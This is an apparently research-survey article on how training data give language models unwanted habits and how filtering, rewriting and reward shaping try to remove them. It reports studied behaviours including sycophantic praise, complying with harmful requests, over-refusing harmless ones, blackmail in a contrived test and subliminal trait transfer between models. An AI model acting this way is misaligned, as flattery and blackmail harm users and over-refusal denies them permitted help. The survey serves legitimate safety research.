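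The researchers sort response pairs into topics by the features that appear in either response, regardless of which response won. If they sorted by the difference between the two responses, the test would only reproduce the sorting rule. They also compare each topic with the others, because accepted responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many features look preferred. They then keep only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

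A second version of the analysis starts from the prompt. It selects the prompts that most strongly express some group of features, such as physics, and compares how accepted and rejected responses differ on those prompts with how they differ in the rest of the dataset. This can reveal that flattery is preferred in answers about physics, even if it isn't preferred overall.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran the preference training and measured how the features in the model's responses changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes for broad features ($R^2 = 0.9$) and 58% for prompt-specific features ($R^2 = 0.58$). Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, and the researchers expected such small groups to have little effect. However, about 250 examples were enough to teach Tülu 3 a habit, so a small group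 isn't always harmless. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts.

Standard safety benchmarks did support one broad prediction. The analysis found preference pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model complied with more of the benchmarks' harmful requests after preference training than before.

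### Repairing the Dolci model

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their remedies on planted traits: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and mentioning goblins. They rewrote about 5% of the supervised responses to show a trait, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the accepted response showed it. The model trained on the goblin data then mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions.

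They then repeated the preference training with one of four remedies: inoculation prompting, steering, reward shaping or deleting the tokens that expressed the trait. All four generally reduced the traits a lot, but deleting tokens was less reliable for a trait spread over a whole response, such as formality. The researchers had built their detectors from examples of each trait, so the experiment shows what the remedies can do after a correct diagnosis but doesn't test whether the analysis would have found the traits.

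#### Formatting habits

Preference training on Dolci also makes the model use more bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. A text search can count these, so the researchers didn't need a judge model. They targeted one habit at a time and measured how far it fell back toward its level before preference training. Token deletion and reward shaping worked best overall and mostly preserved accuracy on reasoning tests.

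However, targeting one habit usually suppressed the others too. For example, a linear probe trained to detect bold type partly responded to decorated text in general. Sparse autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but they also reduced the targeted habit less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder splits bold type into several features, perhaps one for each kind of markup, so suppressing one leaves the others active. The wider effect may suit a developer who wants plainer answers, but not one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables.

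#### Safeguards

To repair the loss of refusals, the researchers calculated a refusal direction using the model from before preference training. They used it to find pairs in which the rejected response refused and the accepted one complied. They then either dropped the 5% of pairs with the largest gap between the two responses along this direction or used reward shaping, which changed the training loss according to the size of the gap. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on safety benchmarks, then the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

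| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | 5% of pairs dropped | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

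Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses. Bhalla and colleagues prefer it, calling it the only method that fairly consistently combined more refusals of harmful requests with few refusals of harmless ones. But the table shows that on three of the four models, reward shaping left the model answering fewer harmless requests than before preference training. Dropping 5% of the pairs brought harmful responses below their level before preference training, though only barely on Llama, and on every model it kept more of the gain in answering harmless requests than reward shaping did. Both remedies kept most of the improvement in reasoning from preference training. Which one is better depends on how a developer weighs harmful responses against refusals of harmless requests.

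For the two smaller models, the researchers tried several strengths of each remedy and reported the best. They don't report a comparison run that drops a random 5% of pairs. Random removal seems unlikely to cut Tülu's harmful responses from 19.7% to 5.0%, but that comparison would make the smaller improvement on Llama easier to judge.

Two other remedies did less well. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of the safeguard results because they couldn't get consistent improvements from it. The first version of steering pushed the model away from refusal while it trained on the accepted responses, so that it would have to learn to refuse more strongly. This barely helped on Tülu 3 70B, where 17.9% of responses were harmful. The trained models also responded less to the refusal direction, perhaps because they had learned to work around it. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses,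 so that training would penalise refusal less, lowered the figure to 8.8%.

#### Four narrow behaviours

The prompt-specific analysis identified four narrower problems: recognising which benchmark a question came from, writing a crude kind of fan fiction, making up links in answers on sensitive topics, and praising users who ask about physics. Ordinary preference training made all four worse. The table shows the best repair result for each problem, tested on 100 prompts. Lower figures are better.

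| Behaviour | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Best repair | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly names the hidden benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% | Reward shaping |
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | Keyword filter |
| Links that don't work | 37 | 412 | 354 | Filter for web addresses |
| Praise for the user, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | Reward shaping |

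Only the reduction in broken links was statistically significant. A simple text filter achieved it by dropping the 9,732 pairs with a web address in the accepted response, but this undid only about 15% of the increase. Reward shaping using a direction built to detect the behaviour did worse at all four strengths tried. If the text filter caught most of the pairs with links, the model must have learned to add links from something else in the data, perhaps a general preference for long lists of resources.

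Removing the groups of pairs that the analysis had linked to a behaviour did not help either. Without the fan-fiction group, which made up 0.3% of the data, the score was 3.91, slightly worse than after ordinary training. Without the group linked to benchmark recognition, the model named the benchmark 28% of the time, compared with 25% after ordinary training. With 100 prompts, differences this small may be noise.

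Bhalla and colleagues offer two explanations. First, narrow behaviours are mixtures of concepts, and other data may reinforce one of them. They found a much larger group of similar fan fiction in the supervised training data, so the model already had the behaviour before preference training. Second, the preference data may contain too few clear examples for the remedy to work on. General sycophancy was already high before preference training, and stronger reward shaping only returned it to about that level while making the model less accurate. The tilt formula predicts this for a trait that the starting model already has.

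Retraining doesn't seem to fail just because the intended change is narrow. In another experiment, the researchers used reward shaping to make the model more poetic, applying it only to about 6,400 pairs whose accepted response was creative writing. The model's stories and poems became more poetic and did better in a creative writing comparison. Its other answers hardly changed, and its average reasoning score stayed within one percentage point of the original. But it is easier to strengthen a desired trait that has thousands of clear examples than to remove an unwanted habit whose source is uncertain. Strengthening a trait also doesn't require finding every example that taught it.

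### How much the diagnosis changed the repair

Because Murray and colleagues knew the trigger in Tülu 3, they could write counterexamples in the same question form. Deleting the traced data also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding the trigger gave a better result than deletion.

The diagnosis had a clearer effect in OLMo 2. The researchers needed only the ranking to delete pairs, which reduced the unwanted compliance by 63%. Reading the highest-ranked pairs gave them a reason to swap the labels instead, and tracing the pairs to their source models gave them a third option. Both reduced the behaviour further than deletion did, but swapping the labels slightly lowered maths performance, and the third option probably removed much more data.

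For Dolci, the researchers mainly learned from the analysis what to repair. They then tried a similar set of remedies on most problems and compared the results. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* presents this approach as targeted repair "instead of a guess-and-retrain loop". Goodfire sells tools based on this work, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The safeguard results support the claim fairly well, because a direction measured before preference training led to large improvements on all four models. The broken-link results don't support it, because the researchers trained five repaired versions and the one that worked best required knowing only that the answers had too many links.

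The three projects also lack different controls:

| Control | Tülu 3 inventions | OLMo 2 compliance | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of the same amount of data | No | Yes | None reported |
| Training on the observed failures | No | No | No |
| Simpler or rival ways to choose the data | No | Toxicity judge and gradients | Text filters for some behaviours |
| Check for side effects | Rejection of false claims | Maths, instruction following and refusal of harmless requests | Reasoning tests and, for safeguards, harmless requests |

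Goodfire could easily have added the missing arm, which trains on observed failures, for OLMo 2. It already had 150 requests that the earlier model refused and the later model complied with. Adding these to the training data, with the refusal as the accepted response, would have tested whether a few corrected failures could reduce the fault as much as removing 30,000 traced pairs. If they could, a developer who had noticed the fault would not have needed to trace it.

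It is also unclear how far the OLMo 2 result extends to other faults. That fault came from one training stage, the researchers could isolate its trigger, and thousands of pairs in the training data matched it and seemed to teach it directly. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested variants of the same method on a range of behaviours in OLMo 3 and had much less success.

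## Behaviours that filtering the traced data did not remove

When a chat model has an unwanted habit, its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data are an obvious place to look for the cause. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* concluded that most safety-relevant traits in the Gemini models come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. If a limited number of SFT examples teach a habit, deleting them and retraining should remove the habit.

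In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested whether deleting the training data traced to a behaviour would remove that behaviour. They expected deleting 5% or 10% of the data to be enough. For six of the seven behaviours they studied, targeted deletion generally worked no better than deleting examples at random.

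### Seven behaviours and four rankings

Rosser and Lee used a reduced version of Ai2's training recipe for OLMo 3 7B. They started from the checkpoint just before SFT, after pretraining and "mid-training", a further 100 billion tokens that concentrate on maths, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample with the same mix of categories as Ai2's full SFT dataset. They trained LoRA adapters instead of the full weights. The adapters' rank of 64 limits how many independent patterns each weight update can contain.

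They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

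For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 100 questions. Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples in four ways:

- **Probe:** a larger OLMo model wrote responses that strongly showed or avoided the behaviour, and a simple classifier learned to tell their activations apart.
- **LLM judge:** Gemini 3 Flash read every training example and scored it from −5 to 5.
- **Activations:** this variant of the method that Goodfire used on preference pairs looks for examples on which fine-tuning shifted the activations in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
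- **EK-FAC:** this was the influence-function approximation, and it took about two hours on eight high-end GPUs.

For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% of examples, or the top 25% in a second set of runs, and retrained from the same checkpoint. At 10%, none of the rankings clearly beat random deletion except on refusal, and deleting 25% did little better.

The model retrained on the data selected by the probe for ethical frameworks scored like the checkpoint before SFT on the target behaviour and on every other behaviour. The retraining had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant, but this would have looked like a second success if only the target behaviour had been tested.

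The most surprising result is for "your feelings are valid", which the model used as often after Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 training examples as it had before. Only about 0.2% of the training examples, roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Adding a keyword filter would have been useful, because it would have guaranteed that all of these were deleted.

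Bold type is even easier to find, so the researchers removed bold markup from the training data and retrained the model. The share of answers with bold type did not fall. This result is less certain, because a reader who tried a quick replication with Claude reported that removing bold from the right part of the data did help. In that replication, the checkpoint before SFT already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original study. The reader warned that the replication might differ from the original in subtle ways, such as the choice of questions.

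For one behaviour, presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted more and more data in the order of the judge's ranking. The behaviour became less common, but random deletion reduced it just as much at every step.

### A positive control on financial advice

These failures could mean that the rankings or the retraining didn't work. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each ranking to delete half of the mixture, retrained, and had GPT-4o judge 100 answers to each of eight questions.

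| Examples deleted | Bad examples among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random half | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| All the bad examples | 6,000 | 0% |

The control rules out a general fault in the procedure for three of the four methods. The judge, the probe and the activation method all found harmful examples, and deleting them changed the retrained model. The evidence is weaker for EK-FAC, because its advantage over random deletion is within sampling error with 800 answers per model. EK-FAC also deleted more bad examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment less, the reverse of its pattern in the bad-advice experiments by Paulo and colleagues.

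This was also an easy test. Half the data were bad, and all the bad examples were about finance, so a method could do well by recognising the subject. The control doesn't show that the same methods could find a few dozen relevant examples among 25,000, or a weak influence present in all 25,000.

### Traits that fine-tuning teaches and traits that it elicits

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new trait, or it can elicit one, meaning that the model could already behave that way and the examples only make it do so more consistently. For instance, a model may have learned in earlier training to imitate a chat assistant that uses bold type and discusses both sides of a question. Any fine-tuning data that make it act as an assistant could then bring out both habits, even if the data contain neither.

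Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for their results. SFT may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread across the data, or it may elicit an assistant persona that already includes them. Both explain why deleting selected examples does little. A spread-out cause is also hard to trace to particular examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution methods perform worse when the training documents are redundant.

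Training on a narrow part of the data doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Most of the behaviours still appeared when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the checkpoint only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. The model trained only on coding problems became more liberal and more inclined to present both sides. This could be because coding answers carry faint traces of these habits, or because training on coding answers is enough to elicit the persona even without such traces.

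The checkpoint before SFT gives a better test, because an elicited trait should already be there. But this checkpoint often strays from the question, and only 14.5% of its responses passed a test for usable assistant answers. Rosser and Lee therefore compared only the usable answers. Separately, they started the checkpoint's reasoning with "Okay," which is how it often begins when the checkpoint acts as an assistant. These adjustments brought its behaviour closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. A sizeable difference remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, and the "Okay" opening did not increase refusal.

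| Behaviour | Targeted deletion beat random deletion | Appeared after training on code alone | Difference left after the adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No | Sizeable |
| Validating feelings | No | Yes, but weaker | Sizeable |
| Bold type | No | Yes, but weaker | Sizeable |
| The other four | No, apart from the failed retraining run | Yes | Smaller or none |

In another test, Rosser and Lee took responses from Ai2's published SFT model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the earlier checkpoint continue them. The checkpoint showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validating feelings, so they conclude that SFT actually teaches those two. This test may overstate what the checkpoint would do unaided, because the fine-tuned model had written the opening and may have already led up to the behaviour.

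Refusal fits the distinction well. Training on code alone did not produce it, but it appeared when Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Adding a random quarter instead would show how much the ranking mattered, though the deletion runs already show that the ranking is informative. The four behaviours in the last row of the table fit the persona explanation.

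Neither explanation fully fits validating feelings. The tests suggest that SFT teaches this behaviour, but filtering didn't remove it, so the model may learn it from many examples that don't contain the phrase. For instance, general warmth towards users might be enough to teach it.

Rosser and Lee then started from the checkpoint before mid-training. Mid-training included data from Tülu 3, which Ai2 reused in the SFT dataset, so mid-training could have supplied the persona. The earlier checkpoint gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and starting its answers with "Okay" did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as in the main experiment, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours.

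Filtering worked only somewhat better from this checkpoint on the two behaviours tested, most clearly for validating feelings with 10% of the data deleted. If mid-training were the whole explanation, filtering should have worked much better. Training on a narrow part of the data also reproduced the behaviours less fully than before. So mid-training seems to explain part of the failure, and a cause spread across the SFT data could explain much of the rest. Pretraining may also have contributed, since the web contains plenty of writing by chat assistants.

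### Limits of a small training run

Only 49% of the reduced model's answers passed the usability test, compared with 98% for Ai2's published SFT model. Models that scored lower on the behaviours often scored lower on usability too, so some apparent changes in behaviour may be changes in the model's ability to give usable answers.

The measurements were also imprecise. With 100 answers, a share near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about seven. A filter with a modest effect could therefore look no better than random deletion. Retraining took most of the time and money, so Rosser and Lee ran the progressive deletion on only one behaviour with one ranking.

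The LLM judge may have had unsuitable instructions for some behaviours. Its prompt was the same for every behaviour except for the scoring rubric. The shared instructions were to ignore the topic of an example and look for indirect influences such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance. That might help to trace a political leaning, but it seems a poor way to look for bold type. The probe did not have this problem, because it was trained on responses that either showed the behaviour itself or avoided it, but it also failed.

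Filtering could look either better or worse on a 1% sample than it would at full scale. The published model trained on about 100 times as many examples, and that much data might teach habits that the reduced run only elicited. It would also contain more near-duplicates of whatever a filter deleted.

### Traits inherited from another model

A trait may also come from the model that wrote the training answers. Developers often generate SFT data by having a teacher model answer prompts, and a student trained on those answers can pick up the teacher's habits. For OLMo 3, the teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

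Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* tested this by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the teacher. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on OLMo's original answers instead. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on the choice of teacher.

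The researchers then changed only the answers to prompts related to each trait. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the trait, and using Gemini's answers for only these prompts was enough to produce it. But deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

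So a developer could correctly identify the relevant 5% to 7% of the data, delete it, and wrongly conclude that the diagnosis was mistaken. The remaining Gemini answers presumably contain milder or related forms of the behaviour, which still teach it to the model when nothing contradicts them. The diagnosis is less specific for blackmail than for doubts about the date. Almost every group of prompts tested affected blackmail, including one of only 89 prompts, whereas doubts about the date responded specifically to the prompts about dates.

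*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with openly available models. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time, and the student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Of the 20,000 prompts, 844 were role-play. Conmy either deleted these or replaced their answers with answers from a model that rarely blackmails.

A second experiment was about Chinese censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of politically sensitive questions about China. The student was a small Llama base model. A classifier found only four examples about sensitive Chinese subjects among the 20,000 training examples. Conmy tried adding 660 new prompts about China, with answers from a more honest model, as well as deleting those four examples.

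| Training data | Blackmail | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 4.7% | about 1% |
| All the teacher's answers | 25.8% | over 30% |
| Related prompts deleted | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Better answers to related prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

When Qwen answered the 660 new prompts instead, the student denied 48% of the facts, so the improvement came from the honest answers and not just from having more prompts about China. Conmy calls this a "whack-a-mole" fix because it corrects the symptom without removing whatever in Qwen's ordinary answers passes on the censorship. The fix also requires knowing which prompts matter. Conmy says the connection between role-play and blackmail was not obvious beforehand, and doubts that automated searches will always find such connections.

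Stricter filtering also did little to reduce negative emotion. Conmy trained a student model, a Qwen base model, on answers from Gemma 3 27B after deleting every example that a judge rated even 1 out of 10 for negative emotion. Combining several passes of the judge raised the number of deleted examples from 1,011 to 1,988, but the student's average negative-emotion score only fell from 0.68 to 0.63. When Conmy also deleted every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but stayed just as negative, so it was not simply imitating what it knew of Gemma's reputation.

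### Whether subliminal learning could be the cause

Subliminal learning might explain why filtering fails. A student model trained on a teacher model's number lists can pick up the teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that this also works with code and written reasoning, even after filtering out references to the trait. The paper proves that one small training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights.

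A simplified version of the argument shows why the subject of the data doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, its outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the loss is half the squared difference, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The dot product of this change with $\delta$ is

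$$\eta\,\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because $\delta$ is then no longer a small change to the student. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models.

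Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for OLMo's habits because neither of its teachers shares its base model. The teachers and students in the Google DeepMind and Conmy experiments also started from different weights. Those traits must have been passed on by something in the text that different models can learn, such as mild forms of the behaviour that filters miss.

Subliminal learning also varies greatly between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a large effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect peaked at a middle adapter rank, which depended on the animal the teacher loved, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The effect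 also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Traits can therefore spread differently through adapters than through full fine-tuning, which is another reason to repeat Rosser and Lee's experiments with full fine-tuning.

Where subliminal learning does occur, editing the data may not stop it. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) found that fixing the values that carried a trait did not end the student's dependence on its teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for the trait in the weights instead, by fine-tuning the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and searching for a component that all the weight updates share.

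### Rewriting the traced examples

Deleting an example removes its push towards a behaviour, but rewriting its response can add a push in the opposite direction. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether an influence ranking can be useful even when deletion fails. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four small models, they used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the SFT examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses.

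Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions consistently made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect, so the ranking contained useful information that did not show up in the deletion test. Rewriting worked well on examples from both ends of the ranking. EK-FAC seems to have found examples relevant to abstention without reliably predicting the effect of deleting them.

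Luo and colleagues then tried the method on refusals in OLMo 2 7B. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, the safety score rose from 0.79 to 0.88 when they rewrote the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful to refusal, but only to 0.80 when they rewrote random ones. When they deleted the examples at either end of the ranking, it was 0.78. Rosser and Lee did succeed in filtering refusal, but they deleted at least four times as large a share of the data, and their best rankings came from the probe and the LLM judge, so the two results may not conflict.

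The rewriting also lowered the model's score from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless prompts. Luo and colleagues suggest that their examples of refusal were too broad to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Stripping bold type from the training data, also a form of rewriting, failed in Rosser and Lee's experiment, possibly because it produced few real counterexamples. A plain answer to a coding problem doesn't discourage a model from using bold in an advice column, just as ordinary answers from Qwen did not teach Conmy's student to be honest about China. A stronger test would add plain answers to the kinds of question where the model normally uses bold.

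## Targeted and generic data compared at equal budgets

A developer could put the same effort into writing examples that fit a diagnosis or into collecting ordinary ones. The oldest tests of this choice use counterfactually augmented data, which people make by editing existing examples just enough to change the right answer.

### Edits that flip the label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a comment about a scene in a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

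These workers revised reviews to change the label without editing the cues, the reverse of what Feder and colleagues did. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers had no reason to edit either word, so after the revisions both words occurred about equally often with each label and no longer predicted it. The method can therefore balance cues that nobody has identified, as long as the workers know what makes a review positive.

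To test whether the edited reviews helped more than additional ordinary ones, Kaushik and colleagues trained some models on 3,400 ordinary reviews and others on 1,700 ordinary reviews plus an edited version of each. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network without pretraining.

| Test data | Bi-LSTM, ordinary | Bi-LSTM, half edited | BERT, ordinary | BERT, half edited |
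|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 80.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 59.6 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The gains on edited film reviews are the least informative, because the test edits came from the same workers as the training edits. The last three rows, which use outside datasets, are better evidence. Across these three datasets and five kinds of model, the half-edited set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained less than the Bi-LSTM, perhaps because its pretraining text already included examples where the spurious patterns didn't hold.

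Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, which, like MNLI, asks a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on 1,700 original pairs and 6,600 edited ones, BERT was right on 64.6% of new pairs with an edited first sentence, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the BERT trained with edited pairs was 4.3 points less accurate than the one trained only on ordinary pairs. They didn't test these models on sentence pairs from another source.

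### No advantage over ordinary sentence pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested it on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of texts. Training on the augmented set worked no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. It worked better than training on the 1,700 originals, so without the equal-size comparison the edits would have seemed to help.

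The edits also made RoBERTa less robust on one test, the MNLI pairs with "and false is not true" added to the second sentence. It did worse on these after training on the 1,700 originals plus 6,600 edited pairs than after training on ordinary pairs or on the originals alone.

Edited pairs are also less varied, since most of each sentence stays the same. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Editing probably doesn't cost much less than writing, either. Workers in the SNLI study spent about four minutes on each edited sentence, and Huang and colleagues cite a finding that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one.

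### Why small edits can teach too little

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute these results to the features that workers leave unedited. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating a pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. A worker can make the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears in both the true version and the false one, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. But numbers matter in this task, since changing "two" to "three" would also have made the sentence false.

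The arithmetic is the same as for "horror". Let the labels of the two versions be +1 and −1, and let $x$ be a feature that the edit leaves alone. The pair's contribution to the covariance between feature and label is proportional to

$$x \cdot (+1) + x \cdot (-1) = 0.$$

The zero helps if $x$ is a spurious cue and does harm if the model needs $x$. Joshi and He prove that, for a simple linear model, editing every useful feature teaches the model to ignore the spurious ones. They also show that editing too few useful features can make the model worse than one trained without edits.

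One experiment sorted the SNLI edits by type and compared RoBERTa models trained on sets of equal size. Each set contained either 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, or 1,400 ordinary pairs. The model trained on edits that insert words was right on 79.3% of new insertions, compared with 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. On edits that add or remove a negation, the insertion-trained model was right only 55.0% of the time, compared with 69.3%. Mixing more types of edit into a set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI. On a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions, however, training with single-word replacements beat the ordinary data on all five types of edit tested.

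The benefit of edited data also depended on the amount of data and the model. On MNLI, edited data did better only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because ordinary examples keep adding new features while workers keep making the same kinds of edit. In another comparison, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, but RoBERTa, which has more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. The benefit may therefore be even smaller for today's models.

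Joshi and He also found a likely reason for the harm on negation. Negation words tend to signal a contradiction in SNLI, as they do in MNLI, and the workers' edits strengthened that link. Inserting "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. On natural MNLI pairs where a negation word doesn't signal a contradiction, RoBERTa was right 55.7% of the time after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

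A diagnosis could have prevented this failure. In the inoculation test by Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 100 examples aimed at the negation cue almost repaired one model. The comparison is rough because the models and training sets differ, and the 100 examples shared a phrase with the test. Still, it suggests that the SNLI edits failed partly because they targeted the task as a whole, since nobody had told the workers which cue to break.

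### Letting a model write the edits

Language models can make larger and more varied changes than crowdworkers told to change as little as possible. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used two versions of GPT-2, one trained on positive reviews and one on negative. To make a negative sentence positive, they had the positive version write a new sentence that kept the topic words, such as "movie" and "plot devices".

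They replaced 2,203 of 8,173 ordinary training sentences with these rewrites and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.9% on Amazon reviews and from 77.9% to 78.7% on Twitter posts. It stayed at about 94.7% on Yelp and fell by about a third of a percentage point on ordinary film reviews. Using the same number of human edits instead gave higher accuracy on Twitter (80.3%) and equal accuracy on Amazon.

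These gains are small, but the rewrites were also poor. The researchers checked 50 examples and found that only about half had the opposite sentiment, so many of the training labels were probably wrong. In another experiment, they had GPT-2 write sentences with the required sentiment without keeping the topic words, which is close to adding generic synthetic data. RoBERTa then did worse on every test set except ordinary film reviews. Keeping rewrites close to the original therefore seems to help, even when the edits are imprecise.

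### Diagnosed weaknesses in law and finance

In 2026, two projects compared data chosen from a diagnosis with random data from the same source. Both diagnosed missing abilities rather than unwanted cues. Random data can help with a missing ability, just as someone who struggles with contract law will learn something from almost any set of legal exercises, but it won't weaken a cue if it contains the same spurious correlation.

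Gupta and colleagues designed CRAFT to find weaknesses in the detailed marking schemes that experts write for professional questions. A legal question might have one criterion for citing the right statute and another for applying an exception. The method has five steps:

1. A language model describes the ability that each criterion tests.
2. Similar abilities go into a tree, with broad ones such as reasoning about regulation near the top and narrow ones such as cross-border tax avoidance rules further down.
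3. The model under test answers all the questions, and a judge model marks each criterion as passed or failed.
4. A search from the top of the tree selects the weakest abilities at any level, provided that each has more than 30 criteria.
5. A language model writes 40 new questions for each weakness, and a teacher model answers them.

The researchers compared CRAFT with EvalTree, an earlier method that builds its tree from whole questions. EvalTree can identify the kinds of questions a model does badly on, but not which part of the answer was missing. A third arm generated data from randomly chosen questions in the same field. Each arm had a budget of 1,000 examples. The table gives average scores on 13 held-out benchmarks, seven legal and six financial.

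| Model | Law: random | Law: EvalTree | Law: CRAFT | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
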